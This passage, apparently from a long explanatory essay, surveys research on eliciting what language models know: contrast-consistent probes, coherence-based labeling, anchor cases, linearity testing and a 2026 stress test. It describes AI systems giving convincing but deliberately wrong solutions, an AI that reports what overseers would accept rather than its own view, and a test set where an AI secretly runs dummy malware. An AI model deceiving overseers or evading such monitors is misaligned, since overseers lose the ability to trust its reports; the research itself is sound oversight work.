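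Requiring only a new direction in the activations causes the opposite problem. For example, Roger's 20 perpendicular CCS probes may all have classified the statements nearly the same way. A useful search would have to look for features that give different answers on the questions that matter, and researchers may not know in advance which questions those are.

### Simulated minds

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who ran the banana experiments, doubt that only a few features resemble truth. They expect a very capable model to simulate many other agents and to represent what those agents know much as it represents its own knowledge. The model would probably have room for these features, because neural networks can store more features than their activations have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

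The simulated agents need not be human. A misaligned system would probably understand well what an aligned one would think. A careful reasoner also asks what would follow if it were wrong about something, which may involve representing a near-copy of itself that differs only on that point. The near-copy would be as knowledgeable and confident as the original, so Burns's confidence test could not distinguish them.

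Burns could reply that a model would simulate such agents only occasionally, and his claim was about features that it represents consistently. But the model might not represent its own view consistently either. Farquhar and colleagues found that changing the prompt changed which features their methods recovered, and they suspect that some features appear only with the right prompt. Counting only the features that are always present shortens the list, but makes it less certain that the list includes the model's own view.

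The model's view could also be missing because it is inconsistent. Keeping probabilities consistent across a large set of claims is so hard that the team thinks a dangerously capable superintelligence would be easier to build than one with mostly consistent beliefs. Leela's contradictions are a small example of knowledge without consistency. If a model's actual beliefs contain contradictions, a search for consistency might reject them and select a more consistent account that the model attributes to someone else.

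Much of the disagreement is about what the original CCS results showed. The probes often matched human labels, but so would the beliefs of a simulated educated person. Farquhar and colleagues therefore saw no evidence that the model's own knowledge was among the features CCS had found. An overseer who wants only accurate predictions, and doesn't care whose beliefs they reflect, has the same problem. The simulated agents may disagree about the future, and the available answers may not show which agent is right.

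The team acknowledges that its case against a short list is conceptual and that it has no solid evidence that the list would be long. It also considers it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes to others. Researchers could then search for a property that distinguishes the two, but the team tried to define one and failed. The team said it would be more optimistic if someone demonstrated such a difference in a model's internal mechanisms, found an objective way to tell whether the model's knowledge is among the recovered features, or designed a loss that singles out that knowledge for a clear logical reason.

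### How many rivals there could be

One commenter on Burns's argument thought that the number of truth-like features could be astronomically large. Suppose a model gives each of *d* unrelated facts its own direction, with a value of +1 for the claim and −1 for its negation. A linear probe can label each claim true or false independently, and every combination of labels satisfies the negation rule. There are 2ᵈ combinations, so 300 facts allow more than 10⁹⁰ such probes.

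The commenter did not expect real models to be organized this way, but thought they might store facts in groups, such as claims that Democrats believe and Republicans do not. A probe could then label each whole group true or false. With 20 groups, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, consistent viewpoints.

Another commenter objected that a model has a limited number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the number of features cannot grow exponentially with the size of its activations. This is a good objection to the idea that a model computes a million separate viewpoints, but a linear probe can build any of those viewpoints from 20 computed features. CCS searches over probes, so a limit on what the model computes does not guarantee that CCS will have only a few truth-like features to choose from.

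Overseers can tell even a million candidates apart with only 20 bits, if they have questions on which the candidates differ. Without such questions, they need another reason to prefer one combination, and simplicity is an obvious one.

### How simply a model represents truth

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report that posed the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, apparently wrote a reply to Burns arguing that success depends on how simple it is to read truth from the model's activations. If a linear probe can do it, he argued, then reporting the truth is much simpler than almost any way of producing answers that merely look true. A search without labels would then probably work, but so would a probe trained on labels with a penalty for complexity. If truth is hard to read, both are likely to fail. On this account, doing without labels matters less than Burns supposed.

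Christiano compared getting a model to report the truth with getting it to report whatever answer best fits the training objective. For a model trained on human writing, the second would often mean reporting what a person would write. He thought reporting the truth would more likely than not remain the simpler option for some time after models surpass people.

He was less persuaded by Burns's reasons for expecting this when a model understands things people do not. He worried most about a system whose knowledge has no connection to language. A Go program may evaluate a position better than any human without representing the sentence "White is winning", in which case a probe could not find that sentence's truth value.

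Burns replied that he didn't intend to rely on simplicity alone. He hoped to combine enough properties that only truth would have all of them.

Simplicity would help rule out the million viewpoints above, since most of them accept and reject groups of facts in no particular pattern. It would help less with simulated people. Burns suspected that current models represent what a human would call true in a roughly linear way. If a model also represents its own view linearly, the two views would be about equally simple. The near-copy that is wrong about one thing would be almost as simple as the original.

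### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to remove rival features of the kind that had misled CCS in the banana experiment. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, they changed only the normalization step of CCS.

Their method first averages the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair. The label and the truth value are opposite in the two texts, so they should roughly cancel out, while an added word such as "Banana" remains because it is in both. A clustering program then groups similar averages, which should separate the Banana pairs from the Shed pairs. Finally, the method normalizes each group separately.

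The probes had detected the added word through its product with the label. Within the Banana group, this product has the same value in every text labeled "positive", so subtracting the group's average removes it. The reviews' sentiment still varies within the group, so the signal for the correct answer remains.

The table shows accuracy on Mistral-7B, an open model. The last column is for a probe trained on correct labels.

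| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with distracting words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| General claims, default prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| General claims, Professor Smith prompt | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

Clustering recovered much of the accuracy lost to the distracting words. It made almost no difference on the general claims, many of which test common misconceptions. On those claims, the choice of prompt still changed accuracy by about 10 points or more, while the labeled probe did equally well with either prompt.

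Laurito and colleagues state that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge. Clustering can remove a rival feature that depends on something both texts in a pair share, but not one that behaves like truth. What a typical person would believe is opposite for the two texts, just as truth is, so it also cancels out of the averages and remains after normalization.

The paper also weakens part of the case against CCS. On Mistral-7B, only a few of the ordinary CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion, though most did no better than chance on the reviews. When her opinion was only implied, the researchers could not reproduce the original result on any of the three models they tried. CCS stayed accurate on all three, with or without clustering. A feature that diverts the search from truth in one model may therefore be harmless in another.

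### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, made a more ambitious attempt in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model, without using a probe. It then uses those labels as worked examples or training data for the same model.

ICM scores a set of labeled examples *D* in two ways. The first term, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others:

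P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples).

Here *xᵢ* is an example, such as a question with a proposed answer, and *yᵢ* is its label. If the model gives each of four labels a 90% chance when shown the other three, the score is 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42. If it can only guess, the score is 4 × log 0.5 = −2.77. A model could also predict the labels perfectly if they were all the same, so the second term, I(D), counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem that are both labeled correct. The total score is

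U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α sets the balance between the two terms and usually starts at 50.

The researchers illustrate the score with four statements. One is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is the reverse. The other two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. If exactly one statement in each pair is true, only 4 of the 16 possible labelings remain. Two of them favor the good behavior in one pair and the bad behavior in the other, which makes the labels hard to predict from each other. Of the other two, one favors good behavior in both pairs and one favors bad behavior in both. Both follow a clear pattern, and only the model's understanding of "harmless" favors the labeling that prefers good behavior.

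Trying every labeling of thousands of examples is impossible, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fixes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an earlier one, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score.
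4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it accepts the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and gradually decreases.

Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape a poor starting point. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at a temperature of 10, but less than a 1% chance at a temperature of 1. The search needed two to four steps per example on average.

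The table gives the accuracy of Llama models on four tasks. The last column gives the accuracy of models trained on correct labels, except on the task of choosing the better reply, where the models were trained on one person's judgment of each pair.

| Task | Asking directly | CCS | ICM | Training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
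| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very skeptical because these results looked too good. They repeated the experiment with a file that contained no labels, and one of them independently replicated the findings with different code. They later used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

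The blog task is the most relevant to superhuman systems, because the model was much better at it than people. Five annotators read pairs of posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and correctly told which was which in about 60% of 100 test pairs, although their labels were perfectly consistent. ICM's accuracy was 80%, but it would have been close to 60% if ICM had found what an annotator would say.

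This is evidence that searching for coherent answers can improve on human judgment. But few people write down guesses about who wrote a blog post, so the model probably had no prominent representation of the annotators' view for the search to find instead. Training text is full of human opinion on medicine and economics. The researchers could also check the result against the bloggers' self-reported genders, and no such check is available for a question that nobody can answer.

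They then designed a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one did. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't depend on whether the poem mentions the sun.

ICM therefore finds the concept that the model most readily associates with the wording of the task, which may not be the concept the user intended. If the model associates "this claim is true" with what educated people accept, ICM could return very coherent labels that track educated opinion rather than truth. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many features satisfy the consistency rules. Mutual predictability does exclude arbitrary labelings, because a model cannot predict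 random labels from one another. But one person's beliefs also predict each other well, and so would those of a simulated superintelligence.

Further tests support this reading. On the misconception task, starting from eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, so the model's understanding of the task mattered more than the examples it started with. Removing the check for contradictions also did little harm on that task, but on the task of comparing replies, it led the search to give every example the same label almost every time. ICM's labels were also better training data than equally accurate labels with random errors. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors follow from that understanding, and asking the model for more coherence is unlikely to reveal them.

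### Coherence as a short description

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, published in January 2026, offers a theory of why such methods work. In it, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set:

χ = Σₙ log₂ p(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1) = log₂ p(all the answers).

An efficient code gives more probable messages shorter descriptions. It describes a set of answers in −χ bits, rounded up, so the most coherent set is the one with the shortest description. Answers that follow from a few general principles tend to have shorter descriptions than a list of unrelated exceptions.

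Coherence is close to ICM's mutual predictability, but ICM predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Suppose a model gives a 99% chance that two linked claims are both true, a 1% chance that both are false, and no chance that they differ. Given either answer, the model predicts the other with 100% probability. "Both true" and "both false" therefore get the same perfect score for mutual predictability, but their coherence is −0.01 bits and −6.6 bits respectively.

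The theory connects description length to accuracy through a bound. Let *L* be the description length in bits and let *N* be the number of questions with correct labels. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on all the questions differs from the accuracy on the labeled ones by at most

√[(2L + log₂e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 1,000 labeled questions and 95% confidence, a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe could be up to 32 percentage points less accurate overall than on the labeled questions, compared with up to 11 points for a set that takes 10 bits. Coherence therefore makes accuracy on the labeled questions a better guide to accuracy on the rest, but overseers still need the labels. The bound also requires the labeled questions to be a random sample of all the questions, which is impossible if there are some questions that nobody can label.

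Description length depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues prove that, within this family of methods, a guarantee on worst-case accuracy is strongest when those probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers (Theorem 5.5). They argue that the best available approximation is a pretrained language model, which has only learned to predict text. This is the theory's main assumption about the model, and it is reasonable for questions that the training text mostly answers correctly, but much less so for questions that people commonly get wrong or have never known the answer to.

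The paper notes that its theorem gives a lower bound for the worst case, so another method could do better on typical problems. It does not compare coherence with the alternatives experimentally. ICM and similar methods also maximize coherence alone, without a separate term for accuracy on labeled questions. The paper conjectures that this is equivalent to including the term under suitable conditions, and supports the conjecture with an informal argument.

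Their own experiments are preliminary. In one, the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B assessed GPT-5's solutions to hard math problems, some honest and others deliberately wrong but convincing. When it scored solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. When it scored about five related solutions together, the honest ones raised each other's probabilities more than the deceptive ones did. The researchers conclude that looking plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, because they only prompted GPT-5 to deceive and did not train it to beat the test.

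In another experiment, searching for coherent answers raised a small Llama model's accuracy on math problems from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, so many runs had lost accuracy by the end. The researchers recommend stopping early, but finding the best round requires knowing the correct answers.

Qiu and colleagues also respond to the objection that a search for coherence could select a conspiracy theory. They argue that the pretrained model already makes most such theories improbable, because they conflict with its training data, and that better reasoning will expose subtler conflicts. This reply covers only false theories that the data contradict. Suppose a popular myth appears so often in the training data that the model assigns a 40% probability to the set of answers based on it and 30% to the true set. The myth then takes 1.3 bits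 to describe and the truth takes 1.7, so the search would select the myth. Qiu and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether the training data are enough to single out one best set of answers.

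## Adding cases whose answers can be checked

An anchor case is a question whose answer people can establish without relying on the system they are checking, such as a forecast whose outcome is now known or a theorem with a matching Lean proof. When a search for coherent answers settles on a popular myth, one anchor case that contradicts the myth can reveal the error.

### How many anchor cases it takes

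Suppose a consistency search has produced a list of candidates of the kind Burns had in mind, one of which tracks the truth. An overseer draws *m* anchor cases at random, tests every candidate on them and discards any that makes a mistake. Suppose also that each wrong candidate errs on at least a fraction *d* of all the cases the overseer might have drawn. It then gets one random case right with probability at most 1 − d, and all *m* of them right with probability at most (1 − d)ᵐ. With *N* wrong candidates, the chance that any of them survives is at most the sum of *N* such terms:

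P(a wrong candidate survives) ≤ N(1 − d)ᵐ.

The bound holds even if the candidates share many of their mistakes, because adding up the probabilities doesn't require independence. For 99% confidence, the right side must be no more than 0.01, which gives

m ≥ ln(100N) / −ln(1 − d).

With 8 wrong candidates that each err on 10% of cases, this is 6.685/0.1054 ≈ 63.4, so the overseer needs 64 anchor cases. The table gives the number for other values.

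| Share of cases each wrong candidate gets wrong | 8 wrong candidates | 1 million wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 27 |
| 10% | 64 | 175 |
| 1% | 666 | 1,833 |
| 0.1% | 6,682 | 18,412 |
| 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to a million less than triples the number of cases needed at any given error rate, while reducing the candidates' error rate from 10% to 1% multiplies it by about ten. So once anchor cases are available, the disputed number of features that resemble truth matters less than where those features differ from truth.

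The overseer has to fix the list before drawing the cases. Otherwise, a search that uses the anchor cases can return a candidate that fits them perfectly but is wrong elsewhere. The known answers also have to be right. If 1% of them are wrong, the true candidate would survive 175 cases only 17% of the time (0.99¹⁷⁵), so an overseer would have to tolerate a few apparent mistakes and use more cases. If the list doesn't include the true candidate, a candidate that survives may still be wrong on a fraction of such cases smaller than *d*.

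### Rivals that are right wherever people can check

The bottom row of the table is the serious one, because educated opinion may belong there, and no anchor case could then remove it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for training. It describes an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers reward correct answers about those measurements. They also want to ask it whether the sun was shining, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so the reward cannot depend on it. One system might learn to answer any question with its own best estimate, while another might learn to give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgments are always correct during training, the two systems earn the same reward.

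Under the theorem, no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may still happen to produce an honest system. The theorem doesn't cover strategies that have another reason to favor honesty, for example from inspecting the system's activations.

Overseers can sometimes raise a rival's *d* from very small to large by choosing better cases. If a rival errs on 1% of random anchor cases, overseers need 459 of them to expose it with 99% confidence. If they can identify a kind of question on which it errs half the time, they need only seven such questions.

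The best cases for telling truth from educated opinion are those where educated opinion was wrong and the right answer is now known. Friedl and colleagues mention the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers had predicted the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody could check the prediction until Johann Galle pointed a telescope there in September 1846. He found the planet about one degree away from the predicted position. A system with a better model of the sky might have passed that check, but one that repeated the experts' figure would have failed.

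Old examples, such as the position of Neptune, no longer separate the truth from educated opinion, because the two now agree. The cases have to be recent enough that the system could not have learned the answer from its training text. A Lean proof that contradicts what mathematicians expected is a good case, and the October manuscripts may contain several. But such a proof would rule out only the candidate that reports what experts thought before the proof, not one that reports what they would accept after reading it.

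### Twenty switches and a lamp

Theoretical computer science has an example where a consistency check and a few anchor cases are enough. It comes from a test that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) credits them with the first study of linearity testing.

Imagine a lamp and a panel of 20 switches. Some of the switches are live, meaning that flipping one always changes the lamp, and the rest do nothing. The lamp is off when every switch is off, so it is on exactly when an odd number of live switches are on. A string of 20 bits describes a setting of the panel, with 1 for each switch that is on. If *f*(x) is 1 when setting *x* lights the lamp and 0 when it doesn't, then

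f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y),

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. A function with this property is linear. Each switch is either live or dead, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible wirings, and each one corresponds to a different linear function.

Now suppose that a program claims to predict the lamp for every setting. An overseer who doesn't know the wiring can run the following test:

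1. Choose two settings, *x* and *y*, at random.
2. Ask the program about *x*, *y* and x ⊕ y.
3. Pass the program if its answers satisfy the equation above.

With three switches, for example, *x* could be 110 and *y* could be 011, so that x ⊕ y is 101. If the first and third switches are live, the correct answers for *x*, *y* and x ⊕ y are on, on and off. These satisfy the equation, because 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

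O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a short proof of what this test shows, which he credits to Bellare and colleagues. For each possible wiring *S*, let *c*ₛ be the share of settings on which the program agrees with that wiring minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 1 across all the wirings, and the chance that the program passes one random trial is

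P(pass) = ½ + ½ Σ cₛ³.

Let *c* be the largest of the numbers. Each cₛ³ is at most c × cₛ², so the sum of the cubes is at most *c*. If the program passes with probability at least 1 − ε, then *c* is at least 1 − 2ε, so the program disagrees with the corresponding wiring on at most a fraction ε of the settings.

If the program passes 1,000 random trials, the overseer can say with 99% confidence that ε is below about 0.46%, because (1 − 0.0046)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01. If so, the program must match some wiring on all but about 4,800 of the 1,048,576 settings. The trials take at most 3,000 questions, and the overseer never has to look at the lamp.

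A program that perfectly follows any of the 1,048,576 possible wirings would pass every trial, so the test doesn't show which wiring the program matches. To find the real wiring, the overseer turns on one switch at a time and looks at the lamp. These 20 observations are the anchor cases, and they show which switches are live.

The overseer still has to find out which wiring the program follows. It can't fully rely on the program's direct answers to the 20 anchor settings, because the program's few mistakes might include some of them. In a method O'Donnell describes, the overseer learns what the wiring implies for a setting *x* by choosing a random *y*, asking the program about *y* and about x ⊕ y, and combining the two answers. Each question on its own is about a random setting, so the program gets it wrong with probability at most ε. The combined answer is therefore right with probability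 at least 1 − 2ε, or about 99%, for any *x* the overseer chooses. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) calls this self-correction the key idea behind the test. If the overseer takes the majority of five such attempts for each switch, the chance of a mistake on any switch is less than 0.02%.

If the program's wiring matches the lamp's on all 20 switches, the program is right on at least 99.5% of all settings, about a million of which nobody has tried. This certificate has 99% confidence and assumes that the lamp is linear and that the program's answers don't change during the test. If even one switch differs, the program is wrong on about half of the settings, because any two different wirings disagree on exactly half.

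The overseer needs both the consistency test and the anchors. Each wrong wiring errs on half of the settings, so by the elimination bound, 27 random anchor settings would also identify the right one with 99% confidence. But without the consistency test, correct predictions of the lamp for 27 random settings would show only that the program's error rate was below about 16%.

The 20 settings also have to be well chosen. Suppose the overseer could look at the lamp only while switch 20 was off. Two wirings that differ only in whether switch 20 is live would then agree on every setting the overseer could check. Even after checking all 524,288 of them, the overseer could not tell which wiring was right, although the two disagree on half of the panel's possible settings.

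The 0.5% error rate is an average over all settings, so the mistakes could all be among the few settings that people use. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* studies how to test for linearity when some inputs are more likely than others. Self-correction also deals with the problem here by giving a reliable answer for each individual setting.

### What open-ended questions lack

The lamp is an easy case because everyone knows in advance that the truth is linear, so the answers for 20 simple settings determine the answers for all the others. Nobody knows a comparable rule relating the effect of an interest rate cut to the side effects of a drug. Logic only relates compound claims to the basic claims they contain, so an overseer who had established 20 basic claims would still need a separate anchor case for the twenty-first.

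The lamp's wrong wirings are also easy to catch, because each gives the wrong result on half of the settings, while educated opinion may be wrong on almost none of the questions people can check.

Self-correction depends on another property of the lamp. The overseer can replace any question about it with two random ones whose answers determine the original answer, so an unusual setting is no harder for the program than a typical one. No one knows how to rewrite a question about a drug's effects in 2040 as two random questions about other drugs. If a system is reliable on typical questions but wrong about that one, the overseer can't use its typical answers to correct the mistake.

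### Random cases and easy cases

How much a set of anchor cases can show depends on how people chose them. Suppose overseers can establish the answer to any question, but only with great effort. They could choose questions at random, work out the answers and count the system's mistakes. If the system gave wrong answers at least 1% of the time, the probability that it would get 300 random questions all right would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. About 300 random cases with no mistakes therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

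This requires no consistency check or list of candidates, and it bounds the error rate, which passing negation checks cannot do. Whenever overseers can get random anchor cases, they should probably focus their effort on them. For the October manuscripts, mathematicians could pick papers at random and read each one to the end. Buzzard instead looked at papers close to his specialty, which is a sensible way to find interesting mathematics but does not give a random sample of the release.

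The result is still only an average. A system that answers a million questions a day with an error rate of 1% makes 10,000 mistakes a day, and a sample of 300 won't show which ones they are.

Consistency becomes necessary when overseers can check only the easy cases. Suppose people can settle 80% of the questions that a system receives, and it answers 300 random ones from that group correctly. Its error rate on the easy group is below 1%, but if it got all the others wrong, its overall error rate could be as high as

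0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%.

Checking more easy cases would never bring this limit below 20%. To get it lower than that, overseers need either a rule that ties the hard answers to the easy ones, as linearity does for the lamp, or evidence that a system that is accurate on easy questions will also be accurate on hard ones.

### Training on easy questions

Easy-to-hard generalization means training a system on questions people can grade, in the hope that it will also be accurate on questions they can't. In 2024, Hase and colleagues reported that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that same year that models trained to give answers did not always generalize in this way, but that reward models, which score answers, could.

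Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more negative conclusion after measuring difficulty differently. Most of the earlier work had used human judgments, such as the school grade of a question. Kordi and colleagues took the published results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and applied a standard method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, so that the chance of a correct answer is

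P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model one unit higher in ability has a 73% chance. The researchers divided each benchmark into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They trained a model on one group at a time and measured how much its accuracy on the other nine groups changed.

The gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but its accuracy fell quickly on the harder half. When the difference was large, training sometimes made a model less accurate. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on one group barely changed accuracy on any other. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems,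 Qwen models improved moderately across levels, but Llama models mostly did not. The overall pattern was similar for all seven models, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters.

How hard a question was for people had little to do with how hard it was for models. The strongest correlation between the two kinds of measure was 0.56, for answer length in one set of math problems, and on MMLU-Pro the correlation with answer length was −0.28. Kordi and colleagues suggest that this is why the earlier studies were too optimistic. Many questions that people call easy are hard for models, so training on "easy" questions covered much of the range of difficulty for models.

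This makes the result less discouraging for oversight than it first appears. Overseers choose anchor cases by what people can check, and those cases would also cover much of a model's range. But every question in these benchmarks has a known answer, so none of the studies tests generalization to questions that nobody can answer. The experiments were also fairly small. Each ARC group contained only 117 questions, and a model may gain little from so few examples, whatever their difficulty.

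### The February 2026 stress test

In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested how well easy anchor cases, consistency and combinations of the two work in less favorable conditions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* argues that earlier evaluations were too easy. The test data usually contained no feature more salient than truth, had equal numbers of true and false examples, and included only questions the model could answer. The researchers built datasets that each lacked one of these advantages.

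Each method could use unlabeled hard questions, much easier labeled questions, and a Llama 3.1 model trained only to predict text. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | Labels used in training | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | None | Compares the model's probabilities for the two possible answers |
| Bootstrapped prompting | None | Labels the data repeatedly, each time using its earlier labels as worked examples |
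| CCS and PCA probes | None | Look for a direction in the activations that separates the two texts of each contrast pair |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy questions | Learns from true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| Combined probe | Easy questions | Minimizes the CCS loss on the hard questions and mistakes on the easy ones together |
| Ensembles | None or easy questions | Add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes |

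Bootstrapped prompting is related to internal coherence maximization but takes less compute, and it produces labels of similar accuracy. The researchers also included random baselines, and they trained some probes on correct labels for the hard questions to show what was achievable. As in the original CCS experiments, they used the correct answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's output meant "true".

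They tried two ways of weighting the ensembles. In one, each new probe got a weight of +1 if it agreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise. In the other, probes got more weight the better they did on the easy questions, as measured by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on those questions would get about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

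#### Salient distractors

The first dataset consisted of GSM8K problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers chose one of the two at random and gave it a distracting feature. In one version, they wrote in the prompt that a professor had given the same answer. In others, they added punctuation to the solution or changed its tense.

The professor's answer reduced accuracy the most, by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 with the changed tense. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion was the most salient of the three. They also tried Laurito and colleagues' clustering method with CCS and PCA on the version with the professor's answer, but it did not noticeably help.

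The other two datasets contained natural distractors. One consisted of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except the PCA ensembles matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. The second dataset consisted of comments on news articles. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched whether it was toxic at least as well as whether it was explicit.

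The easy-to-hard probe also failed on both of these datasets, even though it had learned from correct labels. It was trained on statements about which number is larger, which have no political leaning, so the labels could not teach it to ignore political leaning. In the elimination bound, political leaning is a rival that overseers cannot rule out with the easy cases.

#### Unbalanced data

Overseers looking for rare failures will usually have far more good examples than bad ones. In theory, the normalization step in CCS removes the signal for truth if every training example has the same correct answer. CCS and PCA performed much worse when trained only on correct GSM8K solutions than when trained on balanced data. But they did as well as with balanced data, or better, when trained only on incorrect solutions, which surprised the researchers.

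A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences did an ordinary task, and in others an AI system secretly downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. The methods had to rank the safe sequences above the malicious ones after training on data that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

With 99% or 100% safe data, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the balance of the hard data could not affect it because it never used that data. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.67, although CCS had reached about 0.75 with balanced data.

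Remarkably, a probe trained on comparisons between numbers can recognize malware, but an overseer could not have predicted from its performance on numbers whether to expect 0.87 or 0.67. The blog version of the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues' *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that the unsupervised methods did poorly on this task even with balanced data, partly because of distracting features such as the length of the answer.

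#### Questions without an answer

The last dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low ones and political claims something in between. The researchers measured this by comparing how widely the scores vary within each group:

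relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

Here *G* stands for the scores of the math solutions, *P* for those of the political claims, and μ for each group's average. The result is 50% if the two groups have identical scores and 100% if every political claim gets the average math score.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math problems, but every method that lacked correct labels for the hard data had a relative confidence below 60%. If the averages are equal, at 60% the scores for political claims still vary two-thirds as much as the scores for math solutions. CCS learned to tell math from politics instead of true from false. Bootstrapped prompting did well on the math but eventually labeled every politically liberal claim as correct. Its labels were consistent and confident, and an overseer who saw only those labels might have taken them for facts the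 model knew.

#### How much the combinations helped

Combining many probes, or combining consistency with easy labels, sometimes improved the results. The clearest success was on the PolitiFact statements, where only the PCA ensembles followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning. They did not have the same success with the news comments. Canavan and colleagues conclude that neither approach reliably overcomes any of the three challenges.

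The study leaves out several methods that might do better, including some that train the whole model or use more elaborate consistency rules. The easy questions were also very different from the hard ones, since comparing numbers isn't really a simpler form of fact-checking. The researchers got similar results on the modified math problems when they added other easy datasets, but they did not try easy versions of each hard task. They admit that mixing math with politics is artificial, though they consider most of their datasets more realistic than earlier ones.

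They worry most that such failures would go unnoticed. They could see that a method had found political leaning because they had the correct answers. Someone using the same method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people don't notice would have no such answers, and might not learn that the method had failed until it failed catastrophically.

### Weak labels and consistency together

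Some recent results are much better. They come from a related problem in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one, much as a superhuman system would have to learn from people. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that strong models can surpass their weak teachers but still fall short of models trained on correct labels, and argues for trusting weak labels selectively. A common measure of success is the share of this gap that a method closes:

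performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to judge which of two chat replies was better, with a small Qwen model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap at best. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000 according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

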